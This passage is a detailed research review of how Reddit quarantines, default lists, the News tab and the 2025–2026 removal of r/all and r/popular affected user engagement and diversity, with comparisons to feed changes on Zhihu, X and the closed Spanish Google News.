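r/Braincels was a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and Reddit quarantined it on the same day as r/TheRedPill. Copland's figures are simple before-and-after comparisons, but the drops are sudden and large enough that an ordinary decline is an unlikely explanation.

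Lost promotion may not be the main reason activity fell in r/TheRedPill. Copland found that eleven days after the quarantine, its moderators began automatically placing a comment at the top of every post, directing members to an outside forum they also ran. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no official announcements asking members to leave, but they searched the subreddit's pinned posts, so they would have missed these comments. Some of the lost activity probably moved to the outside forum, but Copland had no data on how much.

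The differing estimates for r/The_Donald can be reconciled by looking at timing. Trujillo and Cresci found that activity jumped for about two days after the quarantine and then declined, so a method that measures the immediate change can find a slight rise where a 30-week average shows a fall. Chandrasekharan and colleagues attribute the small rise in their estimate to members discussing the quarantine.

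Trujillo and Cresci also separately analyzed 2,239 core users, who had posted or commented in each of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These users made up about 1% of contributors but wrote more than half of the comments. After the quarantine, they wrote 27% fewer comments in r/The_Donald than a Bayesian structural time-series model predicted, and the researchers conclude that the quarantine affected core users more than other users.

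That conclusion is doubtful because of how they chose the core users. Anyone who stopped posting before the quarantine was excluded, so the group had no dropouts until then. Some members would have lost interest over the next 30 weeks anyway, and a forecast based on the earlier period can't account for this. The 11% fall in comments from all users avoids the problem and is probably a better guide.

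Users who stayed after the quarantines do not seem to have changed how they wrote. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted words from a list of 1,300 misogynistic terms in r/TheRedPill and a list of 100 racist terms in r/The_Donald, and found no significant change in either. Copland found that the share of contributions containing misogynistic terms rose from 24.8% to 25.6% in r/TheRedPill and from 27.6% to 28.0% in r/Braincels. Some r/Braincels members welcomed the quarantine because it would keep outsiders away.

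Trujillo and Cresci used software to rate the toxicity of comments and found more mixed results. Over the 30 weeks after the quarantine, 12.6% of core users' comments in r/The_Donald counted as severely toxic, compared with a forecast of 13.6%. The share dropped at first, then climbed past its earlier level. The researchers call this a strong long-term increase caused by the quarantine, which seems too confident. Toxicity was already rising before the quarantine, and Trump was impeached in the later months, which could easily have made a pro-Trump forum angrier.

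The news that members shared inside r/The_Donald hardly changed after the quarantine. Elsewhere on Reddit, 67% of core users' news links went to unreliable outlets before the quarantine and 72% did afterwards. This comparison does not account for earlier trends, so the rise may have begun before the quarantine.

A quarantine could also have prompted members to seek help leaving their movement. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, tested this with r/exredpill, a support community for people leaving anti-feminist movements. Quarantines of three anti-feminist communities, which let members stay, produced no clear rise in r/exredpill's activity or its number of newcomers. Bans that forced members out of two of those communities raised activity in r/exredpill by an estimated 88% and 65%.

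### The default list

The default list had the opposite effect from a quarantine. It gave a few communities a steady supply of members who had never asked to join and who had to unsubscribe if they wanted to leave.

In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) studied ten subreddits that Reddit added to its default list, four in July 2013 and six in May 2014. They analysed 45.7 million comments from 2011 to 2016. r/NotTheOnion, which collects true news stories that sound like satire, grew from about 240,000 subscribers just before it joined the list to more than three million a year later.

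People who are subscribed to a community automatically may never open it, so Lin and colleagues also counted active users, people who left at least one comment in a given month. This number jumped in all ten communities. In the following year, it tripled in r/DataIsBeautiful, grew by about 8% in r/EarthPorn, which shares landscape photographs, and fell by about 9% in r/Books.

The researchers suggest a simple model of the difference:

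$$M_{t+1} = (1-p)\,M_t + c$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of active users in month $t$, $p$ is the share who leave each month and $c$ is the number who join. The community stops growing at $M = c/p$, when arrivals equal departures. Joining the default list raises $c$, and the community then grows to a new size, which takes longer if fewer members leave each month.

Lin and colleagues offer the model as a starting point and don't test it, but it can also be used to estimate what might happen when promotion stops. In a hypothetical community of 100,000 active users, 10% leave each month and 10,000 newcomers replace them. If newcomers fall by 60%, to 4,000 a month, the community will eventually shrink to 40,000 users, but it will still have 94,000 after one month and about 72,000 after six. If monthly turnover were 50% and newcomers fell by the same proportion, it would have 70,000 users after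 one month and about 41,000 after six.

This could be why r/The_Donald lost more than half of its newcomers while its total activity barely changed at first. Existing members can keep a loyal community active for a long time, so a study that covers only a few months will underestimate how much activity the community eventually loses without promotion. If the model is right, the immediate halving of activity on r/TheRedPill probably had another cause as well, such as members leaving or no longer seeing its posts in their feeds, unless its turnover was very high.

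The ten default communities withstood the influx of newcomers. The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points from a baseline of nearly five in the six months around the change, but was 0.30 points above its earlier level in the year after that. Comments complaining about the quality of posts became slightly rarer. Discussion topics did not become more like those of Reddit as a whole. Heavier moderation was associated with higher scores.

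The later rise in scores may have had nothing to do with joining the default list, because scores also rose steadily in r/Facepalm, a community of similar size that never joined. r/Facepalm had no dip, so the temporary fall is more likely to be an effect of joining. Newcomers also vote, so the recovery in scores doesn't prove that long-standing members were happy.

Attention became more concentrated as the communities grew. Lin and colleagues linked any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month, and the pattern of links suggested that people were gathering around a smaller proportion of posts. Promotion can bring a community more readers while most of its posts get a smaller share of the discussion.

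Lin and colleagues treat the choice of communities as an outside shock, which is only partly right. The communities did not choose the date, but Reddit selected new defaults based on traffic, subscriber growth and how much people posted, according to the New Statesman. Communities that were already growing quickly might have kept growing without the list, though a tenfold increase in a year would have been unlikely.

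### Removal from the list

In July 2013, Reddit dropped r/politics and r/atheism from its default list when it added r/Books and r/EarthPorn. Its community manager said the two "just weren't up to snuff" and had not grown and evolved like the communities joining the list. The New Statesman describes the decision and quotes members of both communities who approved of it, but gives no figures for activity before and after.

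Estimating the effect would be difficult even with good data. If Reddit removed the two communities because they had stopped growing, their later growth would have been weak anyway, and comparing them with thriving defaults would exaggerate the damage. Reversing Lin and colleagues' results to estimate the decline would not work either, because people who had joined automatically stayed subscribed, so any decline was probably much slower than the original rise.

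The removal of the whole default list in 2017, when r/popular replaced it, is even harder to study. All the default communities lost their status at once, while r/popular gave more exposure to subreddits that had never been defaults, which are the obvious comparison group. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore combine the losses of one group with the gains of the other. Descriptive figures for either removal, such as subscriber counts, could show a change in growth but not whether the removal caused it.

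### Finding a community through other users

People also find subreddits because other users mention them. Typing a subreddit's name after "r/" creates a link, and *Subreddit Links Drive Community Creation and User Engagement on Reddit* (Krohn and Weninger, 2021) collects all 110 million such links from June 2005 to December 2019. These links appear in about 1% of posts and comments. Many are recommendations, many are jokes, and some are both. For example, someone who posts a world map without New Zealand can expect a reply containing only a link to r/mapswithoutnz.

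About 70 million of the links pointed from one subreddit to another that already existed. Krohn and Weninger sampled these links and measured hourly activity in the linked community for a week before and after each one. Activity was slightly higher after the link than before, mostly in the first 24 hours. It was also higher around a link than around a randomly chosen time, but lower than around a randomly chosen post in the linked community.

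Links often follow activity instead of causing it, because people mention communities where something is happening. The researchers compared activity in the 24 hours before and after each link, and found that 4.5 million links had more activity before and 3.8 million had more after. One would expect roughly this split even if links had no effect, so these counts are weak evidence that links bring people in. The researchers also could not tell whether the extra activity came from new or existing members.

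The evidence that links help start communities is stronger. Another 4.3 million links named a subreddit that did not exist yet, and in about 715,000 cases someone later created it. Nearly 9% of all subreddits appeared within a day of such a link. To test whether this was coincidence, Krohn and Weninger paired each link with a randomly chosen subreddit that was also created after the link was posted. The linked subreddits were created much sooner than the random ones. Some founders may have already planned their subreddits and posted the links as advertising, but other subreddits clearly began as jokes.

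A quarantine leaves these links in place, although anyone who follows one sees the warning page. Along with search engines and outside websites, the links may account for many of the newcomers who still reached r/The_Donald and r/TheRedPill. They are probably a poor substitute for a place in Reddit's feeds, since they bring a short burst of activity at best, while the default list brought new subscribers every day.

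### Why these cases reveal little about diversity

It is fairly clear that promotion brings communities many of their new members, and that most existing members keep participating without it for at least a few months. When Reddit stops promoting a community, the effect on diversity across the site depends on what the people who would have joined do instead. Someone who would have joined r/The_Donald might join r/Conservative, join r/knitting or close the app. These choices would affect individual and aggregate diversity differently, but studies of the quarantined community cannot distinguish between them because their data leave out people who never joined.

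Trujillo and Cresci come closest to measuring how many different communities members took part in. After the quarantine, r/The_Donald's core users as a group commented in 11% fewer distinct subreddits per day than predicted. But they also wrote 18% fewer comments outside r/The_Donald, and people who comment less usually comment in fewer subreddits, so the drop probably reflects lower activity more than narrower interests.

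A quarantine also leaves the feeds running. When Reddit removed r/The_Donald from r/all, the next most popular posts moved up. A quarantine's effect on what people see across the site depends mostly on what the feed promotes instead, and researchers can learn what happens without the feed only by studying a change to the feed itself.

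## Reddit's site-wide feeds: the News tab, r/popular and the end of r/all

The most convincing study of a change to Reddit's feeds is about the addition of a News tab. In June 2018 Reddit added the tab to its iPhone and iPad app, beside the existing Home and Popular tabs, but did not change its Android app. The tab showed popular posts from a few dozen news communities. Reddit chose communities that were actively moderated, followed its rules and required post titles to match the headlines of the linked articles.

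### Who commented more after the News tab arrived

Moehring used difference-in-differences to compare iPhone users with Android users before and after the News tab launched on iPhones. Reddit said at the time that it planned to bring the tab to most devices eventually, so its decision to start with iPhones was probably unrelated to any coming rise in their users' interest in news.

Moehring inferred people's devices from their posts in r/redditmobile, the official community for feedback on Reddit's apps, where people usually say which app they are writing about. This identified 12,419 iPhone users and 13,710 Android users, whose comments Moehring followed from June 2017 to December 2018. They were unusually active, writing about 866 comments each over the period, compared with 92 for the average Reddit commenter. About news specifically, 60% of them commented at least once, compared with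 19% of Reddit commenters overall.

The two groups' overall activity had been diverging before the launch. Moehring therefore weighted the sample so that the groups matched on which of the first six months they had commented in, then used the next six months to check whether their activity moved together. Moehring found no significant difference for comments on news (p = 0.26). Moehring also excluded communities about Apple or Google products, as well as cryptocurrency communities, where a surge of interest in late 2017 had affected iPhone and Android users differently.

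The main outcome is whether someone commented at least once in a given month. Two drafts of the study, from April and August 2022, give somewhat different results. The April draft covers more users (37,401) and follows them for about a year after the launch, compared with six months in the August draft.

| Change among iPhone users | April 2022 draft | August 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Commented in any news community | +3.5% | +3.3% |
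| Commented on politics | +19.6% | +21.8% |
| Commented on technology | +17.3% | +15.7% |
| Commented on business | +106.0% | +80.5% |
| Commented on entertainment | +7.0% | No significant change |
| Entropy across news topics | +12.0% | +8.4% |
| Entropy across publishers' political leanings | +8.2% | +15.9% |

The August figures come from that draft's results section. Its introduction gives slightly different figures for politics, technology and business, apparently left over from another version of the analysis.

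The percentages look large partly because few people already commented on these topics. In a typical month before the launch, 3.3% of the iPhone users commented in the politics community. The tab added 0.72 percentage points, or about one user in 140. The doubling in business comments in Moehring's April draft amounts to about one user in 500. Science, sports, gaming and general news showed no significant change in either draft.

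People mostly added a few comments a month and did not become regulars. The effects on politics, technology and business were also larger among people who had already been commenting on Reddit. The tab seems to have given existing users something else to talk about more than it attracted new contributors.

Politics may have gained so much because the tab opened on a page that mixed all topics, and popular topics took up more of that page. Moehring found that the tab's effect on a topic was larger in months when that topic accounted for more of the 50 most popular news posts. This is only a correlation, and a topic that people are already discussing more will also have more popular posts.

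Another possible explanation is the US midterm elections of November 2018, which fell within the period. This would require the elections to have excited iPhone users more than Android users, which is possible since the two groups differ in income and age. Moehring ran the same analysis on five political communities that the tab did not include, among them r/conservative and r/politicaldiscussion, and found no effect. This makes the elections an unlikely explanation and suggests that the tab did not draw commenters away from those communities.

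### More varied comments, in small amounts

Individual diversity rose on all three of Moehring's measures: entropy, the Herfindahl index and the number of news topics a person commented on each month. The number of topics rose by 0.017 per user, as if one user in 60 had added one topic. Moehring also calculated how much entropy could have risen if everyone had spread their existing number of comments as evenly as possible. The actual rise was 2.7% of that maximum for news topics and 12.2% for political leanings.

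Some of the rise probably came from people commenting more, which tends to raise a person's entropy by itself. We can't tell whether people would have spread a fixed number of comments more widely.

Moehring sorted publishers into five groups by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their articles more on Twitter. The extra comments went to articles from left-leaning and centrist publishers, and the change for right-leaning ones was indistinguishable from zero. More than half of the comments in the politics community were already on articles from left-leaning publishers. So although individuals engaged with a wider range of publishers, the discussion as a whole did not clearly become more politically balanced.

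Moehring concludes that non-personalised feeds can be an important tool against filter bubbles. The study supports this for a popularity feed offered alongside other feeds. But in 2018 the Home tab showed posts from communities the user had joined, so any filter bubble the News tab countered came largely from the user's own choices. The study doesn't show what happens when a popularity feed replaces a personalised one.

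### Were the extra comments worse?

The two drafts reach different conclusions about comment quality. In the April draft, the share of iPhone users who wrote at least one politics comment with more downvotes than upvotes rose by 36.0%. The share who wrote a well-received comment rose by a smaller percentage, and Moehring concluded that the feed had brought in a disproportionate amount of low-quality discussion. The August draft adds comment length and sentiment as measures and concludes that the new comments were similar in quality to the old ones.

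The April and August versions differ less in their results than in their conclusions. In August, Moehring still found that poorly rated and short politics comments had increased more, in relative terms, than highly rated and long ones, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. The August sample is 30% smaller and covers a shorter period, which makes a real difference harder to detect. But it is cleaner, because the April draft had also assumed that people who replied to a post in r/redditmobile used the same device as its author.

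Neither draft suggests that the News tab did serious damage. The 36% rise in April was an increase of 0.23 percentage points. But the August evidence doesn't quite support "similar in quality", and a modest decline in politics is still quite plausible.

### Reading an addition backwards

The News tab's effects don't directly show what Reddit would lose by removing it. Even if people returned exactly to their old habits, the percentage falls would be smaller than the rises, because they would be measured from the new, larger numbers. A 21.8% rise in people commenting on politics would become a 17.9% fall, and an 80.5% rise for business would become a 44.6% fall.

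The fall would be smaller than the original rise if people had joined r/politics because of the News tab and kept seeing its posts on the Home tab. It could be larger, at least at first, if regular readers had stopped opening r/politics directly because the News tab was more convenient. The community would then lose some readers it had before the News tab existed.

The effects lasted through the months Moehring studied, but this could be because people kept using the tab or because they had joined the communities it showed. The small number of extra comments per person suggests that people were mostly responding to posts they happened to see. If so, removing the tab would probably undo most of the effect.

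The comparison is less useful for a feed that people use as their front page. Reddit added the News tab without making users give anything up, but someone who opens Reddit only to read r/all loses their reason for visiting when Reddit removes it.

### What a place on a feed is worth

A feed can affect a community only if people pay more attention to posts because of where they appear. This is hard to establish, since feeds put posts at the top because people already like them. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, separated the two with the help of Reddit's own code, which the company published until 2017. At the time, Reddit gave each post a score:

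$$s = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\log_{10}\big(\max(|u|,1)\big) - \frac{a}{45{,}000}$$

Here $u$ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes and $a$ is the post's age in seconds. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. For example, a brand-new post with 100 net votes and a 12.5-hour-old post with 1,000 both have a score of 2.

When two posts have nearly equal scores, a few votes or minutes decide which ranks higher, which makes a regression discontinuity possible. Moehring took old copies of news communities' front pages from the Internet Archive, recalculated the scores and counted the comments each post received over the next 20 minutes. Reddit adds random noise to the vote counts it displays and doesn't update its rankings continuously, so the recalculated scores sometimes put posts in the wrong order. Moehring therefore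 discarded pairs whose scores were too close to order reliably, which leaves the compared posts' scores slightly further apart than would be ideal.

Moving from second place to first increased comments by an estimated 43.6%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Moving from third to second increased them by about 27%. Moving from tenth to ninth increased them by about 4%, which could be due to chance. A simple comparison of first-placed and second-placed posts would have shown a gap of about 140%, so most of the top posts' visible advantage comes from people wanting to comment on those posts in particular.

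Chan and colleagues analysed a random sample of 10,000 of the 134,661 posts that reached the top 100 of the much longer r/popular feed during their eleven-month audit. New comments declined fairly steadily from rank 2, then dropped sharply below rank 80, even allowing for a post's age, votes and existing comments. Posts near the top also attracted a slightly higher proportion of comments that were toxic or that moderators removed.

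These results are associations. Reddit demotes posts when activity slows, so many posts below rank 80 may have been fading for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rank directly by showing 585 Reddit users screenshots of r/popular with the same ten posts in different positions. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about. A post in positions 6 to 10 had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason. Position didn't significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was.

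Rank directs attention, but these studies measure how attention is divided among the posts on a feed, and the attention one post gains comes largely from other posts. In the screenshot experiment this was true by design, because everybody had to choose at least one post. We couldn't work out how much less people would read or comment without r/popular by adding up the value of every position on it.

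The 1,423 subreddits whose posts reached the top 100 during the audit probably have the most to lose. Reddit has more than 100,000 active subreddits, so fewer than 1.5% of them appeared there in almost a year. Removing such a feed could easily increase aggregate diversity if the replacement sends people to some of the other communities.

### Personalised and popular rankings of the same posts

Moehring's 2023 study also simulates the effects of reordering the top 25 posts in Reddit's politics community in various ways. The simulation combines the estimated effects of position with a model of about 8,300 frequent commenters. In the model, a user's chance of seeing a post depends on its position. The chance that the user then comments depends on the post's general appeal and on the user's taste for publishers of a given political leaning and credibility.

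| Simulated order | Comments, compared with Reddit's formula | Share of comments on high-credibility publishers | Political concentration, compared with Reddit's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −11.4% | About 79% | −1.4% |
| Most comments expected from users in general | +20.8% | 79.9% | −3.2% |
| Most comments expected from each user | +22.8% | 79.0% | +10.9% |
| Most comments on credible publishers expected from each user | +16.6% | 90.0% | +3.3% |

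The last column measures how far a user's comments are from an even spread across the five political groups of publishers. It accounts for the order of the groups, so someone who comments only on strongly left-wing publishers scores higher than someone who comments only on centrist ones.

Most of the gain in comments comes from predicting what people in general will discuss. Replacing the personalised order with the popular one would reduce comments by only 1.7% and users' political concentration by about an eighth. This is the closest thing in the Reddit literature to an estimate of what removing personalisation would do.

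The simulation probably understates what users would lose across the whole site. It covers only people who had chosen to comment in the politics community, and it personalises only by publishers' leaning and credibility. A home feed includes posts on subjects from knitting to cricket, where tastes differ far more. If Reddit showed everyone the same home feed, most people would see many posts that don't interest them.

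The model also holds people's tastes and habits fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that users give up on Reddit because the feed is dull, or grow more partisan because it keeps showing them partisan articles. Moehring tested a simpler recommender system on more than 180,000 users, and for most of them it too favoured a less politically varied set of publishers. This makes the diversity result more believable, though the simpler method could not estimate changes in the number of comments.

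Personalisation did not change the average credibility of what people commented on, but 41.3% of users, mostly those who already favoured less credible publishers, shifted towards such publishers. Moehring argues from this that laws allowing people to opt out of personalisation may be misguided, because a platform could personalise and still give credibility some weight. In the simulation, doing so raised the credible share by 6.8 percentage points and reduced comments by 2.0%. That is a good argument for a different ranking, but users benefit only if the platform adopts one. Until then, someone whose feed steers them towards unreliable publishers may reasonably want to opt out.

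### How Reddit withdrew its popularity feeds

Since late 2025 Reddit has been removing popularity feeds and steering people towards personalised ones, the reverse of what most critics of recommendation algorithms ask for.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Reddit announces that new users will stop seeing r/popular |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | Reddit takes r/all out of its apps as an experiment |
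| February 2026 | Reddit announces that it will remove r/all |
| 2 April 2026 | Reddit starts removing links to r/all from the rest of the site |
| May 2026 | People browsing the app anonymously get a general home feed in place of Popular |
| October 2026 | Reddit announces separate For You and Following feeds |

Until the first of these changes, r/popular was the default feed for newcomers. In December 2025 Reddit announced that it would stop showing the feed to new users "in the near future" and would also remove it from the app's main group of feeds for anyone who did not read it regularly. The feed remained available. Newcomers would get a quite different first impression of the site, while existing users who never read r/popular would lose only a menu item.

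Reddit removed the r/all feed in stages, and sources disagree on when it disappeared from the apps. The marketing newsletter ReddVisible says December 2025. Social9's *Reddit Shuts Down r/all to Promote Algorithmic Personalization*, a post on a software vendor's blog, says the experiments began in January and also covered the sidebar of the desktop site. Both could be right if Reddit began with a few app users and then widened the test, but neither is a strong source. The later dates are more certain. Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform* puts the announcement in February, after an experiment in which Reddit temporarily removed the feed, and TechRadar quotes Reddit's changelog for 2 April.

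It is also unclear what replaced r/all. According to ReddVisible, r/all links now lead to the personalised home feed. Social9 says they lead to the home feed or r/popular, and Nerdist recommends r/popular to people who want to see what is trending. The difference matters for measuring the effect of removing r/all, because r/popular is still a popularity feed, though more heavily filtered, while the home feed is personalised.

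The October change let users choose between two feeds, one of which, Following, leaves out recommended communities. Users received the change poorly, according to Hawkins (2026), *Reddit Is Adding A Popular TikTok Feature, But Users Aren't Happy*. Complaints in the first weeks are a weak guide to what people will do. In its 8 October changelog, which Releasebot reproduces, Reddit also describes the two feeds as still being refined. Because people choose their own feed, comparing the two groups won't show the effect of the recommendations.

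### The missing direct evidence

There seems to be no published study of how these removals affected engagement or diversity, or of Reddit switching off personalised recommendations. The changes are recent, so a study may well be under way or have attracted little notice.

Reddit presumably has some answers from its r/all experiment. The company went ahead, which suggests that the experiment did not show a disastrous loss of whatever it was measuring. This is weak evidence, because Reddit had already decided it wanted people to use more personalised feeds and might have accepted some loss to get there.

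*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment with different rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, and it is more informative about Reddit than most research on other platforms. One ranking inserted posts from credible news sources on topics that interested the user. Another moved posts and comments up if they had qualities associated with bridging divides and down if they contained content such as insults. The new rankings typically reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X, so a result from X may not hold on Reddit. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed. The experiment changed what was on people's feeds but did not remove any feeds.

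Reddit's own figures can't show how people responded to its feed changes, since the number of logged-in users may rise simply because Reddit makes more people log in. *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* (Downes, 2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said that logged-in users bring in more than 80% of its revenue and that Reddit will become a mostly logged-in site, starting with tests outside the United States. This helps explain why the company prefers feeds that depend on knowing who the user is.

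### How a study of r/all could work

Reddit withdrew r/all at different times for different users, which gives researchers a good opportunity to study the effects. App users lost the feed around the start of 2026, and users of the main website lost the links to it in April, but users of old Reddit, the site's earlier design, could still open it. A difference-in-differences study could compare app users with website users in February and March 2026, and website users with old Reddit users from April onwards. Because the date of the app change is uncertain, the safest approach would be to exclude December and January and use autumn 2025 as the baseline.

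The researchers would first have to find out which version of Reddit each person used. Moehring's method of finding people who mention their device in r/redditmobile should still work for app users, and people who ask for help with old Reddit often reveal that they use it. The samples would again consist mostly of enthusiasts. Many would use more than one version of the site, and some app users would switch to old Reddit to get r/all back. The researchers should keep these people in their original groups. If the experiment in the apps covered only some users, the estimate for the apps would be too small, since it would average people who lost the feed with people who didn't.

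To measure individual diversity, the researchers could sample the same number of comments (say, twenty) from each user before and after the change and count how many subreddits they came from. That way, a drop in activity wouldn't look like narrower interests. But this would exclude people who rarely comment, who may rely on a feed the most.

The comparison with old Reddit is the weakest part of this design. People who have kept the old design for years are probably more set in their habits than other users, and their activity may already have been following a different trend. Rerunning the analysis with made-up dates in 2024 and 2025 would show whether the groups' activity usually diverges.

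A study that compared communities would not need to know which devices people used. Some subreddits appeared on r/all but not on r/popular, which has more filters. These lost their main site-wide exposure, while subreddits that appeared on both feeds kept some of theirs. If r/all brought in newcomers, their number should have fallen more in the communities that r/popular leaves out. The study would resemble those of quarantines, except that the communities would have lost exposure through no action of their own and without a warning page or public reprimand. However, they would be an unusual mix, so the results might not apply to an ordinary subreddit.

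Researchers could also study the removal through old Reddit, where r/all survives and they can still see which posts the feed would have shown everyone. They could compare the number of comments on posts that just make its first page with the number on similar posts that just miss it. If that gap shrank after April, the likely reason would be that fewer people were looking at the feed. Researchers would need saved copies of r/all from before the removal. Reddit no longer publishes its ranking code, so they would also have to match posts on votes and age instead of recalculating their scores.

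### What else changed at the same time

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can answer a question without the searcher visiting Reddit. According to *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), Huffman blames declining traffic from Google search for some of Reddit's recent decisions. Search results mostly lead to the main website, so a fall in search traffic would reduce activity there more than on old Reddit or in the apps. A study that ignored this would count the difference as an effect of losing r/all. Studying only people who already commented regularly would reduce the problem, since they depend less on Google to find the site.

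In 2023 Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its API, the interface outside programs use to get its data, and several popular third-party apps closed. Their users had to move to the official app or the website, or leave. These closures came well over two years before the r/all experiment, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden change in 2026. But they limit how far back researchers can extend their baseline, because the mix of people using the official app changed between early 2023 and a year later.

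In May 2026 Reddit also began testing a screen that told some people browsing on their phones without an account to get the app. Windows Central quotes one user who threatened to give up on Reddit. The test could badly distort a study of visits but would barely affect a study of comments, since people without accounts can't comment.

*Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an announcement from September that Reddit will soon limit old Reddit to logged-in users who have opened it in the past six months. This would stop more people from moving there to recover r/all. But the comparison group could then only shrink, so its total activity would probably decline for reasons unrelated to any feed. Following the same individuals over time would be better than comparing totals.

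On 13 November 2026 Reddit ended its RSS feeds, which let people follow subreddits in a separate reading program. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that the company told users there was no replacement. Tsai quotes at least one developer who planned to stop using Reddit as a result. People who used RSS had chosen their own sources, so this removal affected a somewhat different group from those who browsed r/all, but the effects of both removals would appear in the same falling comment counts.

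The cleanest period for studying the website's loss of r/all is probably April to September 2026, before the home feed also changed in October. Researchers who have not already saved the data may have trouble getting it. Chan and colleagues collected their snapshots of r/popular through the public API, but Reddit stopped accepting new requests for access on 31 October and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027.

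## Feed changes, shutdowns and traffic shocks on other platforms

Researchers have studied what happened when platforms other than Reddit hid friends' likes, closed a news aggregator and stopped recommending certain videos. Sudden bursts of traffic on Amazon also give some idea of what its product links contribute. None of these cases is a clean test of removing a personalised feed, but they are most useful for learning which kinds of content people find by another route and which they stop seeing.

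### When friends' likes become less visible

Many social networks show users posts that their friends have liked, including posts by strangers. Zhang, He and Zhang (2025), in *Impacts of Reducing Visibility of Friends’ Liked Content on User Content Engagement*, studied an online discussion platform that made these posts less visible. Users then engaged with less content overall, and the content they engaged with was less diverse.

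Some of the lost engagement moved to friends' own posts and trending topics, while engagement with content that had no social connection fell. In an earlier conference version, *Impacts of Hiding Friends’ Liked Content on User-Content Engagement across Newsfeed Channels*, the feed with algorithmic recommendations was the one that lost engagement.

Hiding one kind of recommendation also reduced the use of another, which is a little surprising. Zhang and colleagues argue that feeds compete when they meet the same social or informational needs and support each other when they meet different ones. A simpler possibility is that people who find the platform duller may open it less often and so see less of everything. Another is that a recommender system trained on clicks has less data when people click less. In either case, a platform that looked only at the feed it had changed would underestimate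 how much total use fell.

The researchers trace the fall in diversity to the loss of niche content that friends had liked. This makes sense, because a friend with an unusual hobby can introduce people to posts that would never reach a trending list. Lower activity alone would not explain why the loss was concentrated there.

The result is hard to interpret mainly because the change may have affected the people doing the liking as well as their friends. People might like different posts, or fewer, once friends are less likely to notice. X made likes private in June 2024, which provides some evidence on this. *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) compares accounts whose posts people might be embarrassed to be seen liking with safer accounts, and likes with reposts. It finds no detectable rise in likes for the embarrassing accounts. In a survey experiment with 203 X users, participants said they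 would be modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the average likelihood of liking a post did not change significantly. If people on the discussion platform behaved similarly, most of the effect probably came from readers no longer seeing what their friends liked.

### When friends replace topics

Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, made roughly the opposite change. It launched in 2011 with recommendations based on the topics a user subscribed to. In 2012 it switched to social filtering, which recommends what a user's connections are engaging with, according to a summary by HKUST (2024), the Hong Kong university where one of the researchers works.

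In *The daily me versus the daily others*, Liu and Cong (2023) studied how the switch changed users' interests. Cong says in an interview for McDonough School of Business' *The Recommendation Funnel* that the switch led users to form about 15% more social ties and subscribe to roughly 20% fewer questions. Whether engagement rose or fell therefore depends on which measure is used.

Users' interests became less concentrated by topic, and popular topics gained fewer subscribers than unpopular ones, so both individual and aggregate diversity seem to have increased. Cong attributes this to social filtering showing ordinary users more of what people with stronger niche interests were reading. That fits well with the results from the discussion platform, where people saw less of their friends' tastes and diversity fell.

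The main reason for caution is that Zhihu was only about a year old at the time, and its users were still finding people to follow. Social ties might have formed faster in that period under any algorithm, and interests might have spread out as the site added topics.

A feed change can affect what people write differently from what they read. Cong, Liu and Han (2025), in *When Connections Depress Contributions*, examined how social filtering affected the volume, efficiency, quality and diversity of contributions to a knowledge-sharing platform, probably in the same switch. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI), which published the paper, concludes in *Curation v. Creation* that social filtering may erode all four. Yet users seemed to agree more with the content and be more satisfied with it, according to the description of the researchers' MSI webinar, *How Social Recommendations Shape Online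 Contributions* (2026).

One possible reason is that a topic-based system shows a question about tax law to people interested in tax law, while social filtering shows it to friends of whoever has already engaged with it. Those friends may enjoy reading the question but be unable to answer it. New users' questions would reach especially few people, because new users have few connections. HKUST mentions this lack of visibility as a drawback of social filtering.

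On Zhihu, the variety of topics people followed increased, while the variety of what they contributed may have fallen. Studies of Reddit that use comments to measure diversity could therefore miss a similar change in what people follow.

### The closure of Google News in Spain

Google News lists headlines and short extracts from many news outlets and links to the full articles. Software selects most of the stories and partly adapts the selection to the reader. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, shortly before a Spanish law imposing a fee for showing such extracts took effect in January 2015. Unlike most removals of algorithmic recommendations, this one came without a replacement.

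In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) used browsing records from people in Spain who ran Microsoft software on desktop computers and had agreed to share their data. They paired each of 2,317 Google News users with someone who had not used the service but read similar amounts and kinds of news after it closed.

The researchers matched Google News users with non-users who read similar news after the closure. From January 2015 both groups had the same ways of finding news, so people who read alike probably had similar tastes. Reading before the closure was a worse guide to taste, because two people with identical tastes would have read different amounts of news if only one of them used Google News. The researchers then compared the matched groups' reading in autumn 2014 and treated the gap as the effect of Google News.

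The researchers report that overall news reading, including views of Google News's own pages, fell by about 20%. They measured gaps in logarithms, and converting this one to an ordinary percentage gives a fall of 18%. The table shows the same conversion for pages on the news outlets' own sites. Landing pages are front pages and section pages.

| Page views by Google News users | All outlets | 20 largest | Smaller outlets |
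|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | −9% | −2% (not significant) | −23% |
| Articles | −25% | −18% | −36% |
| Landing pages | +9% | +15% | −4% (not significant) |

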